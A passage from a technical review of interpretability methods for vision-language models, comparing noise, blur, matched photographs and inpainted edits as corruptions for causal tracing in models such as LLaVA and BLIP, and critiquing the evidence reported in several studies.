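where the β values are small fixed amounts of noise, one for each step. This fades the picture as it adds noise, so the overall spread of pixel values changes little. In a common schedule, β rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. The weights on picture and noise are then 0.72 and 0.69 at step 250, and 0.28 and 0.96 at step 500.

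Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

x′(u) = Σ_v G(v) · x(u − v), with G(v) proportional to exp(−|v|² / 2s²)

Here u is a pixel's position, v is an offset from it, the weights G add up to 1, and s is the width of the blur in pixels. A pattern that repeats every L pixels keeps a fraction exp(−2π²s²/L²) of its contrast. At s = 10, a pattern that repeats every 100 pixels keeps 82% of its contrast, and one that repeats every 20 pixels keeps less than 1%. On LLaVA's 336-pixel images, that blur would erase print, fur and facial features but leave the sky and the colour of a sofa. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) uses a much heavier blur, with a radius of 30, and describes it as removing fine detail while preserving global structure.

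Noise preserves more of an image's coarse structure than it appears to. Averaging over one of LLaVA's 14 by 14 pixel patches reduces the standard deviation of independent noise by a factor of 14. Noise with σ = 0.5 ruins most detail for a human viewer, but it shifts a patch's average brightness by only about 0.036. Clipping adds a bias, since a pixel at 0.2 comes out at 0.30 on average, but this reduces contrast without removing it. DDPM noise at step 500 has a standard deviation of about 0.07 after averaging, while the image keeps its weight of 0.28. An encoder that can average can therefore recover layout and average colour after either noise or blur. The two corruptions differ in fine detail, which blur removes and noise covers with a random texture that natural photographs lack.

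Vision transformers respond differently to noise and blur. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a classifier on blurred images. Its accuracy on new blurred images rose from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%, but its accuracy on noisy images barely changed. Fine-tuning on noisy images likewise barely improved accuracy on blurred ones.

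The strength of the blur affects what patching can find. In the toy model of puppies and goats, a moderate blur might leave A, the animal detector, at 1 while setting P, the puppy detector, to 0, so restoring A would do nothing. A heavier blur would remove the animal too, and restoring A would then have an effect. If the question is about the colour of a shirt, a moderate blur may not change the answer.

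### What pixel noise located in LLaVA

*Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* applies Gaussian noise to 500 whole photographs from the COCO dataset. The researchers asked LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat whether an object shown in the photograph was present, and scored each run by the probability of "yes". They divided the sequence into seven groups, such as the visual tokens over the object, the words that name it, and the last token of the prompt, and restored a whole group at one layer rather than one token at a time.

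Attention outputs had the strongest effect at the last token in the middle layers. The effect of the MLPs shifted from the object's visual tokens in the early layers to the object's name in the middle layers, and then to the last token in the late layers. We would expect this order if the model extracts the object from the image, links it to the question and then answers. *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* does not report the noise level. The correct answer was also always "yes", so a bias towards "no" under noise could inflate these scores, as it could those of Liu and colleagues.

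A second experiment, on uncorrupted images, provides some independent evidence that the middle layers matter. The researchers took the last token's attention and MLP outputs from the layers with the strongest effects and added them again at later layers. This raised LLaVA's accuracy on the adversarial part of POPE from 79.0% to 85.2%. Accuracy was 78.5% when they restricted the procedure to the first ten layers and 80.4% when they restricted it to the last ten.

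### Causal tokens and the object in question

In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) asked whether the most important visual tokens lie on the object the text refers to. They began with CLIP, which gives a score s for how well an image matches a text. For the corrupted run, they added Gaussian noise to the image, and in each patched run they restored one token at one layer of the image encoder. A token's causal score Γ is the scaled patching effect on s.

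Each image came with a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt" and a box drawn around the thing described. They measured how well a token's patch P matched the box B by intersection over union, the area that the two share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU = |P ∩ B| / |P ∪ B|

Across 100 samples, the correlation between Γ and IoU was 0.062. It was low at every layer and rose slightly in the later ones. The test was then run on six larger vision-language models, once with DDPM noise and once with blur. The table gives the correlation and the average causal score of the top-ranked token.

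| Model | Runs | Correlation, noise | Correlation, blur | Top token, noise | Top token, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL | 10 | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 10 | 0.091 | 0.029 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 10 | 0.042 | −0.022 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10 | 0.051 | 0.046 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| InternVL-2 | 6 | 0.040 | 0.012 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SmolVLM | 1 | 0.001 | −0.002 | 0.17 | −0.49 |

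Kumar S and colleagues conclude that a token can be causally important without lying on the region the query concerns. This is clear from some of their tokens, which have high causal scores and no overlap with the box. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because both the overlap measure and the correlation have low maximum values here.

A patch is much smaller than most objects. If it lies entirely inside a box 20 times its size, its IoU with the box is only 1/20, or 0.05. One reported example of poor alignment, a token with Γ = 0.718 and an IoU of 0.049, may well lie entirely inside the box.

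When few tokens matter, the correlation is low even if the alignment is perfect. Suppose an image has 576 tokens, the object covers 20 of them, and a single token on the object carries the whole causal effect. The correlation is then 0.22. If ten tokens matter equally and one of them lies on the object, the correlation is 0.05, about what several of the models showed, even though one in ten is roughly three times the rate expected by chance.

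Another pair of columns in their results suggests that this worry applies in practice. The columns appear to count how many of the ten most causal tokens are also among the ten that best overlap the box. For LLaVA-1.5, the average is 2.0 under noise and 1.8 under blur, while two random sets of ten out of 576 would share 0.17 on average. So most of LLaVA's top tokens lie elsewhere, as Kumar S and colleagues say, but they land on the object far more often than chance would predict. For InternVL-2, the average is below 0.1 under either corruption. The SmolVLM row is hard to trust because it includes a negative Jaccard index (the shared items divided by all the items in either set), which is impossible.

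### Whether noise and blur pick the same tokens

The choice of corruption changes the size of the effects. Switching from noise to blur raised the top token's score in Qwen-2.5 from 0.54 to 0.80 and lowered it in LLaVA-1.5 from 0.95 to 0.64. The scores under noise also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.38 and 0.37. Over ten runs, both shifts are a little more than two standard errors, so they are probably real, but a single noisy run is weak evidence about either model. Blur is not random, and its standard deviations were much smaller, at 0.09 and 0.003.

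SmolVLM's score of −0.49 under blur comes from one run, so it may be due to chance. It could also mean that restoring the token made the match worse, or that the denominator of the scaled effect, s(clean) − s(corrupted), was negative. The denominator is negative when the blurred picture scores higher than the clean one, and a patch that raises the score then gets a negative Γ. This is plausible because *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that damaging a picture hurt initially correct answers overall but slightly increased the model's support for the right option on questions it had first got wrong. Bhutani and colleagues avoided the problem by patching only images that the model got right when clean and wrong when damaged.

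Kumar S and colleagues treat the near-zero correlations under both corruptions as a sign that their finding does not depend on the corruption. That is fair if the finding is only that causal scores correlate weakly with the box, but noise and blur may still identify different tokens. In the example with 576 tokens, suppose that noise picks out ten tokens to the left of the object and blur picks out ten to the right. Both correlations with the object are then −0.025, although the two sets share no tokens.

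Their results include no measure of agreement between the two corruptions. They could easily compute one from their existing scores by taking the ten most causal tokens for each image under noise and under blur and counting how many they share. The count would need a baseline, because two random draws of the same noise will not agree perfectly either. If noise and blur agree about as well as two draws of noise do, the localization is robust to the choice of corruption.

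### Studies that compare kinds of damage

There is better evidence at the level of whole layers that the kind of damage matters little. Bhutani and colleagues compared blur, noise and low light at strengths chosen to reduce accuracy equally. They restored all the visual tokens after one layer at a time and looked for the layer where this repaired fewer than half as many answers as at the start. By that layer, most of the information needed for the answer has moved to the text positions.

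Within a model, this point moved by at most 1.44 layers between the three kinds of damage on one benchmark and by 1.10 on another. It varied much more between models, from about layer 10 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5 to about layer 26 of 48 in Gemma 4. These estimates are imprecise because the study tested only eight layers per model and interpolated between them. Testing every layer around Gemma's crossing shifted the estimate by 2.2 layers, more than the largest gap between kinds of damage. The study also deliberately matched the strength of the damage, so the result may not hold for a light blur against heavy noise. Because it restored the whole image at once, it doesn't show whether the same image tokens matter for each kind of damage.

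Their study also tested how much information pixel noise leaves behind by cleaning the noisy pictures with Restormer, a denoising network that never sees the original photograph. Of the wrong answers that patching in clean states could repair, the denoised pictures corrected 57% for LLaVA and 70% for Qwen2-VL. Restormer may sometimes invent plausible detail, but a recovery this large on multiple-choice questions suggests that much of the evidence was still in the pixels and that the models failed partly because they could not extract it through the noise. Patching under pixel noise therefore locates both states that supply missing information and states that help the model cope with an unfamiliar texture.

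Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, separated these two things inside a vision transformer. They studied SARMAE, a model trained to reconstruct hidden parts of radar images. Radar images suffer from speckle, a noise that multiplies the true brightness R by a random factor S:

I = R · S, with S drawn from a Gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/L

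The experiment used synthetic scenes with known content and L = 1, the strongest case. It measured how much of the lost correlation between the reconstruction and the true scene each patch recovered.

Restoring the first MLP recovered about 80%, more than any other MLP. Within it, 64 of the 3,072 neurons, chosen on one set of scenes, recovered 44.1% on new ones. The neurons most selective for speckle were different ones, and restoring 36 of them made the reconstruction slightly worse. Recovery also depended on scene content, falling to −20.2% when Singh and Krishna gave the 64 neurons clean activations from a different scene, matched for size.

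Singh and Krishna then kept the 64 neurons and changed the noise. The neurons recovered 37.6% with a texture that had speckle's distribution of values but a different spatial arrangement, and 32.7% with one that had a symmetric distribution. The same neurons help under all three textures, but by up to a quarter less than under the noise used to choose them. They did not choose a new set of neurons for each texture, so the experiment doesn't show whether other neurons would work better under other noise. In a second model, trained on ordinary photographs, restoring the third MLP was most effective, rather than the first.

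The encoder can also absorb a corruption before it reaches the layers under study. *Where Hallucinations Live* (2026) reports that noise on the embeddings produced an early peak of divergence in two models that turn pictures into discrete codes. Blurring the picture before encoding reproduced the peak in only one of them. The paper attributes this to the component that converts pictures into codes, which is sensitive to blur in that model and robust to it in the other. A test using only blur would have missed the peak in the robust model, although the layers that produce it were there.

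At the extreme, corruption can replace the entire image. In one experiment, *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* compares replacing the photograph with random pixels, a plain black image, or a plain white image. The researchers ran Qwen3-VL-4B on each replacement and inserted, at every layer, the states that the question's words had in the clean run. When asked to name the object in a natural photograph, the patched model answered correctly 81.9% of the time with random pixels and 91.7% with either black or white. On questions about position, its accuracy was between 94.7% and 96.7% with all three.

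The model also behaved oddly on random pixels. When asked where a coloured shape was, it gave "now" as its most likely next word for all 400 pictures. With the clean text states inserted, it answered "center" for 399 of them. The scaled patching effect was only 0.08, though the correct direction always ranked first among the four allowed answers.

The same study found that the text states had almost no influence on object naming when the second picture was a photograph of a different object, and the model followed the image in 96.7% of 61 pairs. Random pixels show no competing object, so the text states alone can determine the answer, through a route the model seems not to use when the image shows an object.

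## Matched photographs that differ in one concept

Swapping in a second real photograph gives the model a different object and a definite different answer, as swapping a word does in text, whereas random pixels only remove the original object. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) uses such photographs to patch BLIP and LLaVA, and presents them as the first visual counterpart to symmetric token replacement. It calls two photographs matched in this way a semantic image pair and the method NOTICE, short for Gaussian-Noise-free Text-Image Corruption and Evaluation.

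### How labels become pairs

The photographs come from three existing datasets whose labels name what each picture shows. SVO-Probes labels each photograph with a subject, a verb and an object, and two photographs make a pair when their labels differ in only one of the three, such as (puppy, lie, grass) and (goat, lie, grass). MIT-States labels each picture with an object and its state, so a pair shows the same kind of object in two states, such as a modern building and an ancient one. Facial Expressions contains 35,887 small greyscale pictures of faces sorted into seven emotions, and a pair consists of two faces with different emotions.

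Each pair becomes a question with two options, such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" SVO-Probes already includes the wrong option. For MIT-States, the researchers sorted the states into colours, shapes and textures, chose a wrong option from the same category as the right one, and used word embeddings to avoid near-synonyms such as "huge" and "large". For the faces, they grouped the emotions into positive, negative and neutral, and chose the wrong option from an opposing group. The wrong option also serves as the incorrect answer in the logit difference.

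The models often failed these questions:

| Dataset | What differs within a pair | BLIP accuracy | LLaVA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVO-Probes | subject, verb or object | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| MIT-States | colour, shape or texture of an object | 44.6% | 67.8% |
| Facial Expressions | emotion | 66.1% | 79.3% |

The scoring accepted an answer only if it matched the right option exactly, including capitalization and verb form. Guessing between two options would score 50%, so wrong choices alone probably don't explain BLIP's 16.1% on SVO-Probes. Many of its misses were probably answers in different words or another form.

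For each dataset, the researchers took 500 questions that BLIP had answered correctly. They put the right option before the "or" in half of them and after it in the rest, so that a habit of picking the first option could not affect the result. For the faces, they used only the five emotions that BLIP could identify. On SVO-Probes, the sample comes from the one-sixth of questions where BLIP recognised the picture and used the dataset's wording. They describe this filter in terms of BLIP's answers, so the LLaVA sample may include questions that LLaVA gets wrong.

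### The puppy and the goat in three runs

In the clean run, the model receives the photograph of the puppy on grass and a question that offers "puppy" and "goat", and it answers "puppy". The corrupted run uses the photograph of the goat with the same question. The patched run also uses the goat photograph, but at one layer the researchers replace the state of the word "puppy" in the question with its state from the clean run, and the model computes the rest. They repeat this for each layer and each word, and separately for the outputs of the MLPs, the self-attention and, in BLIP, the cross-attention.

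They measured how much the patch raised the probability of "puppy" and, separately, the logit difference between "puppy" and "goat". They did not scale either score.

Patching the model's state at the word "puppy" in the text avoids the alignment problem that photographs raise, because the word is at the same position in both runs. In the clean run, that state may carry information about whether the picture shows a puppy.

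This method can locate only what happens on the text side. It can find the layer at which a word or the last token holds the answer, but it cannot trace the evidence back to the visual tokens over the animal. Tracing it that far requires two pictures that are identical except in a known region. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), which traces how models judge whether content is safe, uses such pairs. In its three models, restoring the visual tokens over the edited region recovered much of the clean verdict in early layers and almost nothing in later ones. Restoring the last token became effective at a late layer, which varied by model.

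NOTICE also puts no condition on the corrupted run. Its filter checks that BLIP gets the puppy right, but BLIP may still answer "puppy" when shown the goat, and then a patch has little to restore. Because NOTICE's scores are unscaled, pairs with a small gap between the clean and corrupted runs pull the average towards zero. Later studies are stricter. For its mirrored pairs, *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* required a correct answer to both pictures. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, required the model to get the original right and fail on the altered one.

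### Noise and pairs compared

When the researchers corrupted the image using matched pairs, restoring MLP outputs had the largest effect in the middle layers. When they instead corrupted the text, by replacing both options in the question with wrong options from another question, the effects appeared in early to middle layers. When they used Gaussian noise on the image, as Palit and colleagues had done, the experiment identified only the last MLP layers and no clear attention layers. Image pairs made with a generative model gave heatmaps much like those from the real photographs. The researchers concluded that noise is unreliable for this purpose and that semantic image pairs work better.

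The comparison holds the model and questions fixed, so it shows that the corruption changes the map, but determining which map is right is harder.

Golovanevsky and colleagues' main argument for the pairs is that they locate important computation in the middle layers, where it should be. They cite several studies of language models, including the one by Meng and colleagues. But Meng and colleagues found their middle-layer peak using Gaussian noise, and it mostly flattened when Zhang and Nanda swapped words instead. Golovanevsky and colleagues thus rely on a result obtained with noise to show that noise gives the wrong answer. Even without this problem, a model that reads pictures need not do its work at the same depth as a language model recalling facts, and finding the expected layers is weak evidence for a method meant to discover them.

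*NOTICE* also cites Zhang and Nanda as having shown that noise can produce illusory results, but their wording was tentative and concerned only a few language model tasks. *V-SEAM* repeats the stronger claim and treats it as established for images.

The other argument is that image pairs and text corruption give similar results. The researchers judged this by looking at heatmaps, which they describe as closely aligned, but they didn't measure the similarity. They could have computed a rank correlation between the two sets of effects. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* compares text and image changes numerically. In its three models, the last token takes over at layers 45, 19 and 26 when the text changes, and at layers 44, 18 and 26 when the image changes.

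The two corruptions in NOTICE remove different information. Swapping the photograph leaves "puppy" and "goat" in the question but changes which one is correct. Swapping the options removes both words, so restoring a state may help because it brings back the word "puppy", whatever the picture shows. Even a perfect method could therefore produce different maps for the two corruptions, and similar maps would not prove that the method works.

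BLIP's design offers a more specific explanation for the result with noise. Its later layers keep adding information from the corrupted image to a restored word, and the inflated vectors in Palit and colleagues' procedure can outweigh the restored state's contribution. A photograph of a goat also sends wrong information to the later layers, but in vectors of ordinary size. If this explanation is right, the middle layers do contribute in BLIP and the noise hid their effect. Palit and colleagues left open whether BLIP ignores the image until its last layers, and NOTICE's results suggest that it probably does not.

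This is evidence against adding strong noise to BLIP's image vectors, but not against every use of noise. In LLaVA, the image pairs identify nearly the same location as the pixel noise in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, which pointed to the last token in the middle layers. Of the twelve LLaVA heads that NOTICE lists as important only when the image changes, ten are in layers 14 to 18 of 32, and they too act at the end of the prompt. Neither study set out to match the other, so their agreement about the layers is some of the better evidence for both.

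### The attention heads that recur

Golovanevsky and colleagues next patched one attention head at a time and measured the effect by the logit difference. In BLIP, they patched the cross-attention heads at the correct option in the question. In LLaVA, patching at that word had almost no effect, at most 0.016 on average. Patching at "Assistant:", the end of the prompt, gave effects of up to 0.4, so they used that position.

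They counted a head as important if its effect was more than two standard deviations above the average, a rule close to the one Zhang and Nanda had used. Heads that passed consistently across the three datasets they call universal. In BLIP there are three:

| BLIP head | Corruption under which it matters | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 11 | text only | outlier suppression |
| Layer 3, head 0 | image and text | object detection |
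| Layer 5, head 3 | image only | object suppression; outlier suppression on faces |

The functions of these heads were inferred from attention maps. Head 0 in layer 3 links a noun in the question to the patches that show what it names, and in the face images it links the emotion to the mouth. Head 3 in layer 5 attends away from the object. Outliers are uninformative patches that receive very high attention from the average head. An outlier suppression head spreads its attention over the other patches instead.

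In LLaVA, they report seven heads that matter under both corruptions, all of which mainly suppress outliers. They conclude that cross-attention heads ground words in the image and that LLaVA's self-attention heads do not. The exact list of heads is uncertain because the main text includes head 2 of layer 28 where the accompanying table has head 7 of that layer, and an appendix counts six universal heads instead of seven.

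If the effects followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of heads would pass a cut-off of two standard deviations, which is 3 of BLIP's 144 cross-attention heads and 23 of LLaVA's 1,024 heads. The evidence is therefore that seven LLaVA heads pass on all three datasets. If passing were a matter of luck, a head would do this with a probability of about 0.023³, and the expected number of such heads would be 0.01. These seven heads therefore do something that all the tasks share.

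The heads found by swapping photographs and those found by swapping answer options may overlap for an ordinary reason. LLaVA produces its answer at the end of the prompt, and both swaps change that answer, so a head that helps to write the chosen answer there will restore "puppy" in either case. Golovanevsky and colleagues take the overlap to mean that vision and language convey similar information to the model, and they see it as a challenge to the view that text dominates. But these heads would appear in both sets even if the model handled the two kinds of information in entirely separate parts until just before the answer. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could patch the same heads on a question with no picture, where a head that only writes answers should still matter.

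In BLIP, image pairs gave effects of up to 20% on SVO-Probes and MIT-States, while text corruption gave up to 6%. The paper takes this as a sign that BLIP relies more on the image. But it does not divide the effects by the total damage, so the larger number could also mean that changing the photograph did more damage than changing the words.

Later findings contradict their claim that LLaVA's self-attention does no grounding. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) found that LLaVA and several similar models each have a few self-attention heads whose attention consistently falls on the object the text refers to. According to *Gaze Heads* (2026), the 2025 paper selects these heads by ranking them on how much they attend to the image and how tightly that attention is concentrated, excluding the first two layers. *Gaze Heads* also identifies self-attention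 heads that follow whatever the model is currently describing.

The two findings are compatible if the NOTICE result is read narrowly. Golovanevsky and colleagues visualised the heads that matter under both corruptions. A head that finds the puppy in the picture would not be expected to matter when only the words change, so it would more likely be among the twelve vision-only heads, whose function they do not describe. Their evidence shows that seven of the 1,024 heads do not locate objects, which is not enough to support the broader statement about self-attention.

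### What else differs between two photographs

The labels guarantee that a pair differs in the named concept, but the pictures may also differ in other ways. Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021), in *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding*, built SVO-Probes by running a separate Google image search for each subject-verb-object triplet and taking five results. Three people then checked that each picture showed the subject, verb and object, and 58% of the pictures passed. Finally, three people checked that the sentence written for one picture did not also fit the other, and 68% of the pairs passed. Nobody compared the background, pose, lighting, camera angle or size of the animal, because the dataset was meant to test whether a model can match a sentence to a picture, and these differences hardly matter for that purpose.

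Differences that the labels miss matter in patching, because a patch carries over every difference between the two runs. Suppose the toy model of puppies and goats has one more feature, L, which is 1 when the picture shows a mown lawn and adds 1 to the logit for "puppy". The puppy is on a lawn and the goat is on a rough hillside, but both photographs are labelled "grass". The puppy and goat logits are 6 and 3 in the clean run and 3 and 5 in the corrupted run, so the logit difference falls from 3 to −2. Restoring P or G alone recovers 0.4 of the gap, and restoring L alone recovers 0.2. A researcher who trusts the labels would report the lawn detector as part of how the model recognises puppies.

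These background effects may not cancel over 500 pairs, for two reasons. First, puppies appear on lawns more often than goats do, so the background often favours the same answer as the animal. Second, the filter required BLIP to answer correctly on the clean photograph but not on the corrupted one, which favours clean photographs whose backgrounds happened to help. This would bias the average even if backgrounds were unrelated to the animals. The size of this bias depends on how many of BLIP's failures came from misreading the picture and how many from its choice of words.

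Golovanevsky and colleagues acknowledge that backgrounds vary within their pairs. They argue that vision transformers identify objects correctly in many contexts, so the image encoders in BLIP and LLaVA tolerate minor changes of context and only the semantic content needs to be controlled. They consider such pairs better than masking or noise, which produce images unlike any photograph.

For this they cite *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023), which gives the reply less support than it needs. Vilas and colleagues checked whether the final state of each image token in a classifier, read on its own, gave the highest score to the correct class. This was true of 71.91% of the tokens on the object, but only 44.70% after the researchers deleted the tokens around it. For tokens from the surroundings, the rate was 56.24%,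 and 38.68% after the researchers deleted the object. They concluded that object tokens need context to represent the class well and that the network has learned to include typical surroundings in its representation of each class. They also studied networks trained to classify images, not the encoders in BLIP or LLaVA.

The background of a photograph can change how CLIP, the type of encoder that LLaVA uses, classifies the object in it. The Waterbirds dataset shows the same birds against water and against land. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP classified 88.3% of waterbirds correctly on water and 70.1% on land. For land birds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. Since the birds are the same, the background must cause the drop. CLIP still classifies most birds correctly on the mismatched background, but a drop of 9 to 18 points is not minor.

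CounterAnimal seems to be weaker evidence for the same point. It contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal in usual and unusual places, such as polar bears on snow and on grass, and *SwordBench* (2026) describes a marked drop in CLIP's accuracy on the unusual ones. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that the gap remained after replacing the backgrounds with grey and cropping the pictures to the animal, so the animals in unusual places may be harder to recognise whatever the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) similarly concludes that the dataset largely separates easy pictures from hard ones, and proposes testing with variants of a single image that change the background, the viewpoint or the scale separately. As with the semantic image pairs, the two collections of real photographs differ in more than the label that separates them.

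*When VLMs Trust Context* (2026) tested how much the surrounding scene changes a model's reading of identical pixels. It placed the same patch of printed text, which contained an unconventional spelling, at the same spot in two scenes. One scene suggested the conventional word, and the other presented the text as an identifier, such as a code. Across 11 models, the share of answers that "corrected" the text to the conventional word was 11.15% in the suggestive scene and 6.85% in the other, a difference of 4.3 points. Five models showed a clear effect. When a plain grey background replaced the scene, two of the models corrected the text in 25% and 37% of cases, more than in either full scene. The logit difference, which patching measures, can change a lot even when answers change little, because it can move a long way without crossing zero.

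MIT-States also has noisy labels, which an early image search engine supplied from the text around each picture. *A causal view of compositional zero-shot recognition* (2020) asked human raters to pick the best adjective for each picture from a list and concluded that about 70% of the labels were noise. *WARM-CAT* (2026) repeats that figure and reports that models score better on a cleaned version of the dataset. The figure may overstate the harm to NOTICE, because a label that is not the best adjective on a list can still be the better of two. BLIP's correct answer on the clean picture is also some evidence that its label fits, but there is no such evidence for the corrupted picture. If a picture labelled "ancient building" actually shows a modern one, swapping it in for a clean picture of a modern building would not change the concept being tested.

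The faces are the best controlled of the three sets because every picture shows only a face. But the labels give the emotion and not the person, so a happy face and an angry one usually belong to two people who differ in age, sex and pose. The pictures are also only 48 pixels wide. When they are enlarged to LLaVA's 336 pixels, each 14-pixel patch covers a two-by-two block of original pixels, and the encoder receives a blurred image quite unlike most of its training photographs. Real photographs can therefore still be off distribution for the model.

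SVO-Probes has the images needed for a simple control. Its image searches returned five pictures per triplet, so many triplets should have more than one picture that passed the checks. A researcher could use one photograph of a puppy on grass as the clean input and another as the corrupted input, then patch as before, still measuring the logit difference between "puppy" and "goat". Because both pictures show the same concept, any head or layer with a large effect responds to backgrounds, poses and the bias of the filter. Subtracting these effects from those of the puppy and goat pairs would estimate the concept's contribution.

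Researchers have mostly stopped using matched photographs. Wang and colleagues instead edit only the relevant region of the original picture, because in a matched pair the background or the main object may change along with the intended concept. The NOTICE team has moved in the same direction. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) lists SVO-Probes among the datasets that "often suffer from uncontrolled visual artifacts". For that study, the team collected pictures of single objects on white backgrounds and changed the colour only inside the object's outline, so that a red strawberry became a blue one with the same shape, texture and shading.

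The finding that the end of the prompt is important has lasted better. *Pixels Versus Priors* uses it to choose where to change the model's states, and *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) cites it as a reason to patch only the last token. That study avoids the background problem by showing the model the same picture in both runs and changing the question.

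## Photographs edited by generative models

A researcher can make a counterfactual image by marking a puppy in a clean photograph and having an image generator replace it with a goat. If the edit works, the two pictures share their background, lighting and camera angle, and each visual token covers the same part of the scene in both runs. But the generator also leaves other traces in the image, so patching captures their effects along with the effect of changing the animal.

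### How inpainting works

Inpainting regenerates one region of a picture and keeps the rest. Most current systems use latent diffusion. *Order within Chaos* (2026), a paper on detecting manipulated images, describes the steps of latent diffusion inpainting.

The researcher first makes a mask m, which is 1 for the pixels to regenerate and 0 for the pixels to keep. A network called a variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the picture into a small grid of vectors, the latent, and the software shrinks the mask to fit that grid. The masked part of the latent starts as random noise. A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, guided by a text prompt such as "a goat lying on grass". At each step, the model usually estimates the noise e twice, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

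estimate = e(no prompt) + w · (e(prompt) − e(no prompt))

A larger guidance scale w makes the result follow the prompt more closely. At every step, the software also overwrites the latent outside the mask with the original picture:

z ← m · z(generated) + (1 − m) · z(original)

Here z(original) is the latent of the original picture, noised to the level of the current step. After the last step, the VAE's decoder turns the latent back into pixels.

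Pixels outside the mask can still change. The decoder computes each pixel from several neighbouring latent vectors, so old and new content mix near the edge of the mask, which can leave a seam. The VAE also loses a little detail whenever it compresses and restores a picture, which alters pixels far from the mask too. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) found that detectors respond to these faint changes across the whole picture. Restoring the original pixels outside the mask made the detectors focus on the edited region instead.

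Restoring the original pixels outside the edited area would suit patching, because it confines the difference between the two images to that area. The image encoder would still spread the difference to visual tokens beyond it. RePaint, an older method that runs diffusion directly on pixels, preserves the background without this step. However, it takes about nine minutes for a 256-pixel image, while latent methods take under 30 seconds for a larger one.

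### Stable Diffusion in place of matched photographs

Golovanevsky and colleagues tried inpainting as a substitute for the matched photographs in NOTICE. They took a clean photograph from SVO-Probes, marked the part to change with a contour mask, and repainted that part with stable-diffusion-2-inpainting. The prompt was "a picture of" followed by the subject, verb and object of the corrupted picture. For example, a man sitting on sand became a man sitting on a chair. They set the guidance scale to 8 and the "DDIM value", presumably the number of denoising steps, to 120.

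BLIP's heatmaps from the inpainted pairs resemble those from the real pairs, which is fairly informative because the two kinds of pair have different faults. The real pairs differ in their backgrounds, while the inpainted pairs largely keep the background but contain traces of the generator. If either fault alone had produced the heatmap, the heatmap should have changed when that fault was absent. The researchers compared the heatmaps by eye and layer by layer, so the comparison doesn't show whether the same attention heads matter.

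The edits came closer to the real corrupted photographs when the label used a simple word such as "grass" than when it used one such as "meadow", and the generator sometimes added extra fingers to a hand. Newer generators make similar mistakes. *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a test of whether models notice flaws in generated images, used the inpainting model FLUX.1-Fill to produce malformed fingers, toes and faces without asking for errors in the prompts. The researchers regenerated small body parts inside a tight mask, up to five times per picture, and kept results with one obvious flaw. Low editing strengths often left the original part intact, and higher ones more often changed its structure. In a corrupted image, a weak edit may likewise leave the concept unchanged, and a strong one may deform the object.

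The contour mask also limits the possible edits, because the new object has to fit the old outline. A goat can roughly fill the silhouette of a puppy, but a running puppy does not fit the silhouette of one lying down. Verbs are therefore probably harder to change this way than nouns.

### V-SEAM's pipeline

Wang and colleagues used a longer pipeline with human checks, called V-SEAM (Visual Semantic Editing and Attention Modulating). They started from yes-or-no questions in GQA, a dataset of photographs with labelled objects, attributes and relations.

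GPT-4o was given a question, its answer and a few handwritten examples, and changed one element of the question, so that "Is the chair made of wood?" became "Is the chair made of metal?". People checked the new questions and discarded fewer than 1%, mostly because they used words that are hard to picture, such as "bright" as a colour. A bounding box, from GQA's labels or an object detector, then marked the chair, and the segmentation model SAM traced its outline. PowerPaint, a text-guided inpainting model, redrew that region to match the new question. People rejected about 10% of the edited images because the edit had failed or had changed something outside the region.

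The description fits questions whose answer is "yes", but not those whose answer is "no". For a black shirt and the question "Is the shirt blue?", the example rewrite is "Is the shirt black?", which already matches the picture, so an edit that followed it would change nothing. In a before-and-after example for the same question, the answer changes from "no" to "yes", so the edit must have followed the original question. Because about half of the questions have the answer "no", anyone reproducing the pipeline would need to resolve this discrepancy first.

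Wang and colleagues kept only the pairs where the model answered correctly on the original picture and failed on the edited one. But the questions are yes-or-no and a successful edit reverses the right answer, so a model counted as failing has usually read the edited picture correctly.

The question set has 12,647 items, of which 2,800 concern attributes (colour and material), 4,902 concern objects (animals, vehicles and indoor items) and 4,945 concern relations (positions and actions). The patching experiments must have used fewer pairs than this. For example, LLaVA answered only 77.5% of the attribute questions correctly, so more than a fifth of them fail the first condition regardless of the edit.

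### What the edits located

Wang and colleagues patched LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP, which compresses the picture into a small set of vectors before its language model receives it. They restored the clean attention or MLP outputs at the image tokens or the question tokens, one layer at a time. They measured the rise in the correct answer's logit, averaged over the pairs without scaling.

In both models, restoring image tokens mattered mainly in layers 0 to 5, and restoring question tokens mattered most after layer 15. In between, the models link the picture to the words, which the researchers place at around layers 5 to 10 for objects and layers 9 to 15 for attributes and relations. Restoring the question word that names the target had its main effect in layers 6 to 12. At the last token, the most influential attention layer was 16 in LLaVA and 13 in InstructBLIP, and the most influential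 MLPs came later, at layers 18 and 23.

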